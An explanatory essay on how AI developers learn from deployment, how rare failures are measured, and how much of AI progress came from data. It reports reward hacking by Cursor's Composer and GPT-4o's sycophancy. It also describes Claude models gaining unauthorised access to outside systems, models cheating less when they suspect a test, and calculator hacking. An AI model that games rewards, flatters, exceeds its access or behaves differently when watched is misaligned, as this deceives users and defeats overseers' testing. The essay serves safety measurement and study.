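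Other signals come from incident reports. According to Waymo, a driverless taxi company, operators of driverless cars in the United States must report crashes to the road safety regulator, even those with only minor damage.

Companies can also search conversations for problems that nobody reported. OpenAI has AI models look through past ChatGPT conversations, from users whose settings allow it, for places where the user's mood worsened. The models then look for something ChatGPT did that might explain the change, and software groups the cases by theme. ChatGPT is about twice as likely to break OpenAI's published rules for its models in these conversations as in others. To protect privacy, OpenAI strips identifying details from the data it analyses and reports only overall rates.

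### A new version every five hours

Some of these signals feed straight back into training. Cursor, the company behind the code editor of the same name, trains its own coding model, Composer, on how programmers respond to it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* as a cycle that takes about five hours. The editor records what users do with the current version, software turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards, and reinforcement learning uses the rewards to adjust the model. Cursor then runs automatic tests on the new version and releases it if it hasn't become noticeably worse at anything.

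Because the cycle is short, the model learns from reactions to its own recent work instead of an older version's. This largely avoids the problem Meta had, where judgements were out of date a month later. Cursor could train the model with simulated users, but Jackson and colleagues find it much easier to simulate a programmer's computer than the programmer.

In A/B tests, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These gains were modest, and Composer also learned ways to earn rewards without helping users. Cursor at first threw out examples that contained an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue one deliberately to avoid the penalty when it was likely to fail at a task. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write.

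Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use, because users who are trying to get something done will complain. That is plausible for the broken commands, but the rewards based on user behaviour had encouraged the needless questions. Cursor noticed those questions only because it was also tracking how often the model edited code.

A five-hour cycle can only use reactions that arrive within five hours. Most users currently respond to an edit within an hour, but an edit that causes a fault three months later still counts as a success. Jackson and colleagues expect the wait for reactions to grow as agents take on longer tasks and users check on them less often. Each reaction should then be more informative, because the user will be judging finished work.

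### Robots that get help

Robots at work produce especially useful data, because people step in where the robots fail. Physical Intelligence (2026) describes two companies that use its models. Ultra's robots pack online orders in warehouses, and a remote team takes over when one gets stuck. Recordings from this work, including the corrections, help train the next model. Weave's robots fold clothes in a San Francisco laundromat, also with remote help. When Weave's data went into the pretraining of the model π0.6, people had to step in half as many times per load of laundry.

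One of Ultra's robots worked a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. If that is a share of time, people were in control for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. Three hundred such robots would supply 86 hours of corrections per shift, without anyone setting up tasks just to record them. At 99.6% autonomy, they would supply fewer than ten hours. As autonomy rises, a company therefore needs more robots at work to keep collecting corrections at the same rate.

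The cycle is slower than Cursor's but can still be quick. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes Almond's two-armed robot, which removes rough edges from parts for other robots of the same kind. Almond taught it the task in four days by recording demonstrations, training, testing, and using the failures to decide what to record next.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

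In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered people. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, involving fresher data, ChatGPT's memory of the user, and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to please people at the expense of honesty or their own interests.

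Before the release, OpenAI ran offline tests, which score a model's answers to prepared prompts, and the results generally looked good. The small group of users who tried the new version in A/B tests also seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy, which none of the release tests measured. OpenAI released the new version because of the good offline and A/B results, despite the testers' unease.

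Users quickly noticed ChatGPT's sycophancy. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes the model uncritically praising virtually any idea and even supporting delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI adds that the model fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. Late that night OpenAI reduced the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, and ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

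The A/B test was unlikely to catch this fault because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. Training had pushed the model towards replies that people like, and the test showed that people liked them. But approval is evidence of how a reply felt at the time, which can be very different from whether it helped. Someone who asks whether to put their savings into a friend's restaurant may well give an enthusiastic answer a thumbs-up, and if the restaurant fails a year later, the rating won't reflect the loss.

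In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Long-term satisfaction is a better measure, but it takes longer to collect. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, or one every two to three months, so three-month satisfaction results for one update would often arrive after the next had replaced it.

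OpenAI also made some quicker changes. It added tests for sycophancy, planned an optional early-access phase for some updates, and decided that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release even when the A/B tests looked good. These changes should help catch sycophancy if it happens again, but they are less help with faults nobody has thought of. The way people use a system also keeps changing. OpenAI acknowledged that it was seeing more people ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than it had a year earlier.

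### How much can a clean record prove?

A company may see no failures in a test and still not know that failures are rare. If each use has an independent chance p of failing, the chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance just 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives

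p ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 uses without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. Showing that a system fails less than once in a million uses takes three million uses without a failure. If one failure occurs, the number needed rises to about 4.7 million.

The rule assumes that future uses will resemble those in the test and that the system will stay the same. Strictly speaking, each update restarts the count, which is a problem for a model that changes every five hours.

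*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its cars have no higher a death rate, a company would need them to drive about 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by the 2013 death rate per mile). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

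That is the best case, because it assumes no deaths. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far the cars would have to drive to measure their death rate to within 20%. That precision requires (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96 deaths, which at the human death rate means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

Google's fleet had driven only about 1.3 million miles autonomously when Kalra and Paddock were writing. Waymo, which grew out of that project, now covers that distance in two or three days. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million miles without a human driver through March 2026, and the company's current figure, which runs through the end of June, is 271.3 million. At its pace of over 4 million miles a week, Waymo would have passed RAND's 275 million in early July.

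Reaching that number doesn't by itself prove that Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. RAND's calculation applies only if nobody died, and Waymo's summary doesn't list deaths separately from serious injuries. RAND's death rate also covers the whole country, including motorways and motorcycles, while Waymo drives in only a few cities. Waymo has also changed its software along the way.

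The evidence on serious crashes is much stronger, because they are more common than fatal ones. Human drivers in the same areas have about 0.21 crashes per million miles in which someone dies or is seriously injured. By the 3/n rule, about 14 million miles without such a crash would show a lower rate, and Waymo drives that far in less than four weeks. Over its 271.3 million miles, Waymo had about three such crashes, while human drivers would have had about 58. A developer can often shorten the wait by counting a more common outcome that usually goes with the rare one. It is reasonable to infer that Waymo's cars also cause fewer deaths, but the inference would fail if the software had a fault that caused very few crashes, nearly all of them fatal.

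If self-driving cars covered 4 million miles a week and had a death rate similar to that of human drivers, it would take about 42 years to measure that rate to within 20%. With ten times as many cars, it would take about four years.

### What a billion users can and cannot find

Chatbots get far more use than cars. Suppose a billion people each send a chatbot one request a day. The table compares how long this service and a trial with 10,000 requests a day would each have to run for a 95% chance that a given problem occurs at least once.

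| Problem | 10,000 requests a day | A billion requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 requests | 7 hours | under a second |
| Once in a million | 300 days | 4 minutes |
| Once in a billion | 820 years | 3 days |
| Only after six months of use by one person | at least 6 months | at least 6 months |

Almost any ordinary failure can therefore appear on a huge service's first day. But if dependence on a chatbot takes six months to develop, the first cases will appear six months after release, possibly in millions of people at about the same time.

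The company also has to notice the failure. Suppose a failure occurs once in a million requests, and software catches every case but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless requests. Out of a billion requests a day, it will flag about 1,000 real failures and a million harmless requests, so a reviewer would have to check about 1,000 flagged requests to find one real failure.

A serious incident can go unnoticed for months even in a company's own test records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. All four happened during security tests in which a mistake had left the model connected to the internet. In July, Anthropic found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. That scan missed some relevant records, so the company didn't find the fourth case,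 from January, until about seven months after it happened. It then searched 481 million transcripts, of which a first pass flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. This search found the same four cases and no others as serious.

GPT-4o's flattery was not rare, so OpenAI must have had examples of it within hours of release, but the company had no measure of flattery that would have drawn attention to them. Some harms don't appear in a company's records. For example, a person who loses money by following a chatbot's advice may never tell the chatbot.

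### When a model suspects a test

A test meant to find dangerous faults before release can mislead developers if the model recognises it and changes its behaviour. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. According to a summary of the institute's findings by the Chinese news site Ifeng, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs of one pre-release test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

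Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never showing such awareness to showing it nearly as often as US models.

A model that suspects a test may still behave as it normally would, so it is important to measure how much the suspicion changes its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Fable 5.2 in a situation that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the older Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and peralice calls the findings very tentative, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is large enough to take seriously.

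In OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar real tasks. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose shifted the results substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the opposite direction when it was incorrect.

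The two findings may be compatible. The line that peralice added nearly revealed the test's purpose by mentioning that the benchmark measured behaviour. If the purpose is what matters, a model may look safer than it is when it guesses the purpose correctly, and more dangerous when it guesses wrongly.

cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that awareness of being tested seemed to shape a choice in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. Anthropic has published little about whether those choices made the model look better or worse, so it is hard to know how to correct the test results.

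### Replaying old conversations

One way around the problem is to test a new model on messages that real users have already sent. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. Software takes a past conversation with identifying details removed, cuts it off after one of the user's messages, and has the new model write the next reply. Another model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After the release, OpenAI runs the same checks on real conversations to see how well the test predicted the model's behaviour.

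The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It compared replay with a set of prompts that had caused trouble for earlier models. When the real frequency of a type of banned content changed by at least half, replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, while the difficult prompts did so in seven. During replay, the models also suspected they were being tested about as rarely as they did in real use.

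Replay was less good at predicting exact rates. Its forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real figure. For GPT-5.4, assuming the same rates as the previous model was about as accurate overall, partly because many of the rates had hardly changed. The worst forecast was for a form of reward hacking that OpenAI calls calculator hacking. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high.

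Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the real product, particularly in the tools the model could use. With a perfect copy of the product, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold, which suggests that better engineering could make the forecasts considerably more accurate. Replay can also reveal faults that nobody was looking for. Williams and colleagues show that it would have exposed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which that fault first appeared.

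When a failure shows up in a single reply, a company can look for it by replaying past conversations instead of waiting for users to encounter it. With three million suitable conversations, it can look for a one-in-a-million failure as fast as its chips allow. Outsiders can do something similar with public collections of chats, although their forecasts are weaker.

Replaying old conversations with a new model can't show how a person would have answered it, or what they would have done after months of its advice. Williams and colleagues saw little improvement when they simulated several turns, but they were tracking faults visible in a single reply. The old conversations also come from people using an older model, so they don't show what people will ask for when a new model can do something its predecessor couldn't.

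## How much of past AI progress came from data that people supplied?

Nearly all the text that language models learn from already exists, so a company can train on it as fast as its chips allow, just as it can replay old conversations. In a small experiment with training methods from 2019 to 2025, better data explained more of the improvement than better model design did. But the data improved mainly because developers chose better among existing web pages. Companies also pay for data made to order, and its contribution is much harder to measure.

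### What counts as data from people

Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote for reasons unrelated to AI, and developers have to choose which text to use. For GPT-2 in 2019, OpenAI collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, so those users did some of the choosing without knowing it. For newer datasets, developers train a classifier, a program that sorts pages, to predict which pages will improve a model.

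Made-to-order data is data that developers pay specialists and annotators to produce, including example answers, comparisons, rubrics and practice tasks. It is the only one of these contributions that makes a developer wait for people. Developers choose among existing text mostly by running software. So even if data caused most of the progress in AI, that progress may have required very little new human work.

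### Progress as computing saved

Researchers usually measure progress in training methods by how much computing it saves. If an old method needs 10^21 operations (single additions or multiplications) to reach a certain test score and a new one needs 2 × 10^20, the new method has a *compute efficiency gain* of 5. In general, the gain f(C) is the number for which

the new method with C / f(C) operations performs as well as the old method with C.

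The gain can depend on C, the amount of computing, so a method that saves little computing in a small training run may save a lot in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) emphasized this point in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, as described below.

Forecasters often attribute AI progress to more computing and "algorithmic progress". The second term covers whatever computing doesn't explain, including better data, and a review in Epoch AI's newsletter suggests that "software progress" would be a more accurate name.

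### Old models with new data

An experiment from September 2026 directly separated the effects of data and model design. For each year from 2019 to 2025, researchers took one openly published training recipe and one public dataset, then trained models on combinations of these recipes and datasets. A recipe covers choices such as the network's structure and the rule for adjusting its parameters. The oldest recipe was GPT-2's, and the newest was that of OLMo 2, a predecessor of Olmo 3. The oldest dataset was OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data with about 9 billion tokens. The newest was UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection that a classifier selected from the web.

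The team used five computing budgets, from 10^17 to 10^19 operations. At each budget it varied model size to find the best balance between size and amount of training text. It then tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. It couldn't compare the models by prediction error, as researchers usually do, because a model's error depends on which text it has to predict.

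| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain per year | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Newer data | 1.51 | 12.0 |
| Newer model recipe | 1.24 | 3.7 |
| Both | 1.57 | about 15 |

Newer data therefore saved 3.2 times as much computing as newer recipes did. These figures are for the experiment's largest runs, which were still tiny. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) cites Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A model trained near that limit would use ten million times as much computing as the experiment's largest runs.

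Careful data selection may matter less for a large model. Useless pages displace useful ones in a small model because its capacity is limited. A large model has more capacity, so its developers may do better to give it more text of lower average quality than to repeat a small, excellent set many times. Small runs also understate the value of improvements in model design. Much of that work made large training runs possible and kept them stable, which saves no computing in a small run that would have worked without it.

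The ranking of datasets also depends on the test. Models trained on The Pile, which includes medical papers, patents, legal opinions and program code, did much worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText. Patents and code help little with multiple-choice questions in everyday English, and a programming test might well have reversed the order. "Better data" in this experiment therefore means data better suited to this kind of test.

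Finally, most of the datasets were selected from the same free archive of web pages, Common Crawl. The experiment included no paid expert data and no post-training, so its twelvefold gain measures better collecting and filtering and does not measure the value of hiring people to write or judge text.

### Dividing a gain that overlaps

These results can't simply be turned into a percentage, because the gains from better data and a better recipe overlap. If the gains were independent, they would multiply, and 12.0 and 3.7 would give 44 together. Changing both gave a gain of only about 15 (1.57^6), so someone who already has the better data gets less out of the better recipe.

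Gains also overlapped when Gundlach and colleagues combined several improvements in model design. They measured a 7.9-fold gain, while multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold gain.

The September team also reported that data and recipe affected test scores mostly independently. Adding a fixed number of points for each dataset and each recipe explained 88% of the variation in scores. This seems to contradict the overlap, but the team measured these effects in points rather than computing. If better data makes scores rise faster with computing, a better recipe that adds the same number of points saves less computing. Some of the disagreement may also be noise, because the team trained only one model for each combination in that comparison.

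Because of the overlap, data's share depends on which improvement one counts first. Suppose a developer starts with the 2019 data and recipe. Switching to the new data first brings a 12-fold gain, and the new recipe then multiplies that by only 15 / 12 = 1.25. Switching recipes first brings a 3.7-fold gain, and the new data then multiplies that by 15 / 3.7 = 4.1. The total gain is 15-fold either way, but data gets far more of the credit when it is counted first.

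The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory, settles this by averaging over both orders. It is best to use logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition, so that two successive doublings count equally. Data's share is then

½ × [ln 12 + (ln 15 − ln 3.7)] / ln 15 = ½ × (2.48 + 1.40) / 2.71 = 72%.

That equals a gain of about 7.0 times from data and 2.1 times from recipes, which multiply to 15. Ignoring the overlap would put data's share at ln 12 / (ln 12 + ln 3.7) = 66%.

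| How to count | Data's share |
|---|---|
| Recipe first, then data | 52% |
| Ignoring the overlap | 66% |
| Average of both orders | 72% |
| Data first, then recipe | 92% |

Taking the average is a reasonable convention, but it doesn't establish what caused the progress. All four figures come from the same measurements. The experiment supports the claim that data contributed at least half of the gain at this scale and on this test, and it would be unwise to use the 72% to claim anything more precise.

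### The case for model design

Gundlach and colleagues reached a very different conclusion when they tried to explain an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small modern model one at a time and measured how much more computing it then needed. Most improvements saved less than half of the computing, far too little to add up to a 22,000-fold gain.

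They then compared the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that processes text one piece at a time. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the trend level for notable models in 2023, gives a 352-fold advantage.

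The other large gain came in 2022, when developers corrected how they divided computing between a bigger model and more text. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that this improved efficiency by a factor of 3.7. All the smaller improvements together contributed a factor of 2.6, bringing the total to about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer and the 2022 correction make up 88% of that total.

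These findings are compatible with the September experiment, which left out both of the large gains because all of its recipes were Transformers and each used its best balance between model size and amount of text. The Transformer gets most of the credit in an account that starts in 2012, whereas an account that starts in 2019 uses it as the baseline and compares what came afterwards.

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on datasets. They cite a study that found most older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency, but claimed a factor of ten for its own new dataset. If data multiplied their total of 3,360 by 3, its share since 2012 would be ln 3 / ln 10,080 = 12%. If data multiplied the total by 12, its share would be 23%. Both calculations ignore any overlap, but they show how much smaller the share is when the starting date is seven years earlier.

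The 352 is the least certain number here. The models behind it had at most 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out in its review that the curves extend about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. A small error in the slope of the LSTM's curve would greatly change the result.

*Scale-dependent* gains like the Transformer's also make the measured speed of progress depend on the baseline. Suppose developers invent nothing new but train larger Transformers every year. Efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, because the LSTM falls further behind at each new scale, but it doesn't grow at all when measured against last year's Transformer. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that AI companies compare new methods with ones only a few months old. If so, their own figures would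 contain little of this illusory growth.

### More computing also means more text

A third answer is that most progress came from neither data nor design. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It used a regression to estimate how strongly a model's training compute, release date and developer were each associated with its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

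Among the best models of each period, compute accounted for 80–90% of performance. Compute grew almost 5,000-fold from the first of these models to the last, while improvements shared by the whole field contributed a factor of 7.5.

However, compute and data aren't separate quantities. Mertens and colleagues calculate a model's training compute as

C = 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. A developer who raises both equally needs √5,000, or about 71 times, as much text to use 5,000 times as much compute. In this analysis the benefit of that text counts as compute. People wrote most of it, so their contribution is larger than any estimate of "data quality" suggests.

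The regression also includes data quality, but spreads it over several factors. Better filtering of web pages counts as shared progress if every company learns it, while one company's especially good dataset counts as part of that company's "secret sauce". Microsoft's models were estimated to be about 60 times as efficient as those of small developers, compared with 2.3 times for DeepSeek's. Microsoft is known for small models trained largely on textbook-like material written by AI, which may explain its lead. Its models may also have done well because this material resembles the test.

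Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, takes nearly the opposite view of recent years. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in what models can do, though compute may still be the most important resource for research. His view is probably the better guide to 2026, at least for Anthropic, because he has access to the company's internal records. Mertens and colleagues had to rely on public estimates of compute, and their data end in March 2025. McCandlish also says that people tend to overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models. But if Kaplan uses "algorithmic progress" in the usual broad sense, it includes better data, so his statement doesn't show how much of the progress came from data and how much from design.

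### How much the experiment leaves out

Comparing released models gives a much faster rate of progress than the September experiment did. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale by estimating one number for each model's ability and another for each benchmark's difficulty. Their main estimate is that the compute needed to reach the same ability falls sixfold each year, with a range from twofold to 50-fold. An older estimate for pretraining alone is threefold per year. Epoch AI guesses in its review that the yearly figure is tenfold once post-training is included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold.

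Even the lowest of these central estimates, a factor of 3 per year, compounds to 729 over six years. The experiment reproduced a 15-fold gain, which is 41% of that total in logarithms, and attributed 72% of that gain to data. Nothing guarantees that the remaining 59% divides in the same way. Data's share of the whole could be anywhere from 29%, if data contributed nothing to the remainder, to 88%, if data caused all of it.

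In its review, Epoch AI considers both better data and scale-dependent design important. One argument for data is that designs have changed too little to explain such rapid progress. If efficiency improved tenfold per year, the methods behind DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as those behind GPT-2 almost six years earlier, yet the two models have similar designs. Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same structure as Meta's much older Llama 2 and does far better on benchmarks. But its training data was both larger and better chosen, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data quality.

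Better data can also come from other models. In *distillation*, developers train a small model on the output of a larger one, called the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance and took 3% as much compute to train. By the usual definition, that is a more than 30-fold gain in efficiency, but this figure leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Some of the measured progress therefore comes from that omission, and the human contribution to it is whatever human-written text the teacher was trained on.

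*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives a rough breakdown that combines several of these causes. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. A small open model called nanochat now matches it on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests for $73, about 600 times less. The essay suggests that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning methods 5, more efficient code 2.5 and better data 8. Without hardware, the factors multiply to 100, so data's share is ln 8 / ln 100 = 45%. The factor of 8 for data is close to the 7.0 in the September result but doesn't confirm it, because the essay's factors are guesses chosen to multiply to 600. Nanochat's improved data is also a selection of existing web pages, this time educational ones.

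### Following the money

Published comparisons based on what companies pay for human data differ by a factor of thousands, even though spending seems to be a more direct measure of the data's importance.

In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang compared the combined 2024 revenue of companies that sell labelled data, including Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, with the computing cost of the final training runs of six leading models, among them GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The revenue was 3.1 times the computing cost.

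The comparison makes labelling look larger relative to computing in two ways. It counts these companies' revenue from all their customers, but the computing for only six models. It also counts only those models' final runs, which are a small part of research computing, as Denain and Wu found for Epoch AI. If the six models' developers spent 9.6% of their research computing budgets on final runs, as OpenAI did in 2024, labelling cost about 0.3 times as much as all their research computing. At MiniMax's 22.6%, it would be 0.7 times.

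One of Zhu and Kang's two single-model examples is SkyRL-SQL, which learned to write database queries with $360 of computing and 600 annotated examples. At an assumed $100 each, the annotated examples cost $60,000, or 167 times as much as the computing. But the $360 doesn't include pretraining, because SkyRL-SQL started from a model that someone else had already pretrained. The case shows that human data can be the main expense of teaching a pretrained model one more skill, which is a much narrower claim than the one in the paper's title.

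More recent figures suggest the opposite. Mercor had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier, according to a financial document seen by The Information and summarised in 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026). About 91% of it, or $559 million, came from companies that build AI models. In the same six months, Anthropic alone spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Mercor's sales to all model developers were 6% of that.

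Anthropic's figure includes the cost of serving customers as well as research. Even if only a quarter of it went on research, that would be four times what Mercor received from the whole industry. Mercor isn't the only supplier, though. Surge AI had already passed $1 billion in revenue, according to Epoch AI, and companies also pay for data through other channels. But spending on computing is growing quickly too. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on it in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the first two quarters combined. This fits Epoch AI's earlier finding that computing costs Anthropic more than everything else put together.

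A vendor's revenue is also an imperfect record of human work. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, which would be $410 million for the half-year. If they earned $100 an hour on average, they worked 4.1 million hours, about 200 times as many as InstructGPT took. Sales can also shift for reasons unrelated to research. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mercor lost Meta's business because of a security breach, and Meta may have bought the same work elsewhere.

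In November, Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), expects demand for specialist knowledge to keep growing as models improve and claims a network of more than five million experts. Mercor has put its weekly workforce at about 30,000, so only a small fraction of those experts can be working at any one time. Foody adds that the company spends three times as much on running AI models as on its own employees' salaries, although the salary figure presumably excludes the contractors.

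*The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what it would cost to pay people to write pretraining text from scratch. It assumes that they type 30 words a minute with no time to think, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. At that rate, a trillion words would cost $2.1 billion. For the 64 models in the study, writing the text would generally have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model, and for GPT-4 about 300 times as much.

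The estimate is deliberately low. It values the Encyclopaedia Britannica at $85,560, although one edition cost $32 million to produce. But the estimate is for work that nobody has to do again, and AI companies paid little or nothing for most of the text. Kandpal and Raffel use the estimate to argue that writers deserve compensation.

| Human data | Compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling companies' revenue, 2024 | Final training runs of six models | 3.1 |
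| The same revenue | All research computing, if final runs were 9.6% of it | 0.3 |
| Mercor's sales to model developers, first half of 2026 | Anthropic's computing, first half of 2026 | 0.06 |
| Cost of rewriting the pretraining text | Cost of training on it | 10 to 1,000 |

The ratios differ mainly because they compare different things, but the last row still shows how long supplying data by hand could take. At 30 words a minute, 2.8 million people would need a year of full-time work to type 10 trillion words. Without the web, language models would have faced the same limit on how fast data could be collected that robots face now, but far more severely.

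Spending on data doesn't show how much the data contributed, either. The filtered web pages behind the twelvefold gain cost very little. InstructGPT used 20,000 hours of contractors' work, which would cost perhaps $400,000 at $20 an hour, and this made its answers preferable to those of a model over 100 times its size. Mercor's contractors together now earn about a thousand times that amount in half a year, but nobody has shown that the benefit grew in proportion.

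### How much needed new human work?

Very little of the progress in pretraining seems to have come from data that people supplied. In the September experiment, the gain from data came from collecting more of the web and choosing from it more carefully. Some of the newer datasets contain pages written after 2019, so people did supply new text, but they would have written it anyway. The only human work that developers had to organise was their own work of designing filters and testing the results. Software can do much of that too, which affects how fast automated research could go.

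InstructGPT's improvement in post-training depended on new demonstrations and rankings from people. Filtering web text could not have supplied these, because the web contained few examples of an AI system answering requests well. Measured by computing saved, the improvement may have been larger than any in the September experiment. But it was an improvement in how much people liked the answers, not in exam scores, so the two shouldn't be compared directly.

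Later gains are harder to attribute to a source. Epoch AI's review lists an estimate that the first reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, gained about a factor of 10 on difficult science and mathematics questions. DeepSeek's experience with R1-Zero suggests that most of this gain came from trial and error with automatic checking. People had to supply the problems and answers, many of which already existed in competitions and textbooks. Office work and medicine have fewer ready-made problems, and most of the money for new human data probably goes to these areas.

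The figures that companies publish about their own progress don't measure these contributions. The curves that Kaplan and OpenAI released show pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Adding a billion dollars' worth of expert tasks during reinforcement learning would not change those curves.

It therefore seems that most of the measured gain from data came from existing text, and that new human work was a smaller effort but essential for making models useful. Nobody knows how much today's paid expert data adds, and Epoch AI's review lists the speed of post-training progress among the field's main open problems. Companies' willingness to pay suggests that they value the next task or rubric at more than its price, but a company in a race may also buy data because its rivals do. A developer could measure what paid data adds by post-training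 two copies of the same base model, one with the paid data and one with only free and AI-generated data, and comparing them on work that neither dataset was designed for.

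## Does alignment research depend on people more than capability research does?

Alignment research probably depends on people more than capability research does. A program can score most capability experiments, but someone has to decide whether an AI system's behaviour is what people want. But AI agents already do some alignment research at software speed, partly by reusing judgements that people recorded earlier. They are less able to replace people in choosing what to test and interpreting the results.

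### An argument from 2019

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, define alignment as making AI systems reliably do what people want, so the subject includes facts about people. They assume that human values are too complex to write down as simple rules. A rule that mentions gender, for example, works only if the system can recognise gender, and some commercial programs misclassified the gender of 1% of white men but up to 34% of black women. Irving and Askell therefore propose asking people about many specific cases and training a model on their answers.

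The answers may be wrong, because people have biases, lack specialist knowledge and can't follow very long calculations. Ideally, developers would use the answers people would give if they knew everything relevant and had unlimited time to think. Since nobody can do that, Irving and Askell look for methods that help people judge better. Whether such a method works depends on how people respond to it, so researchers have to test it on them.

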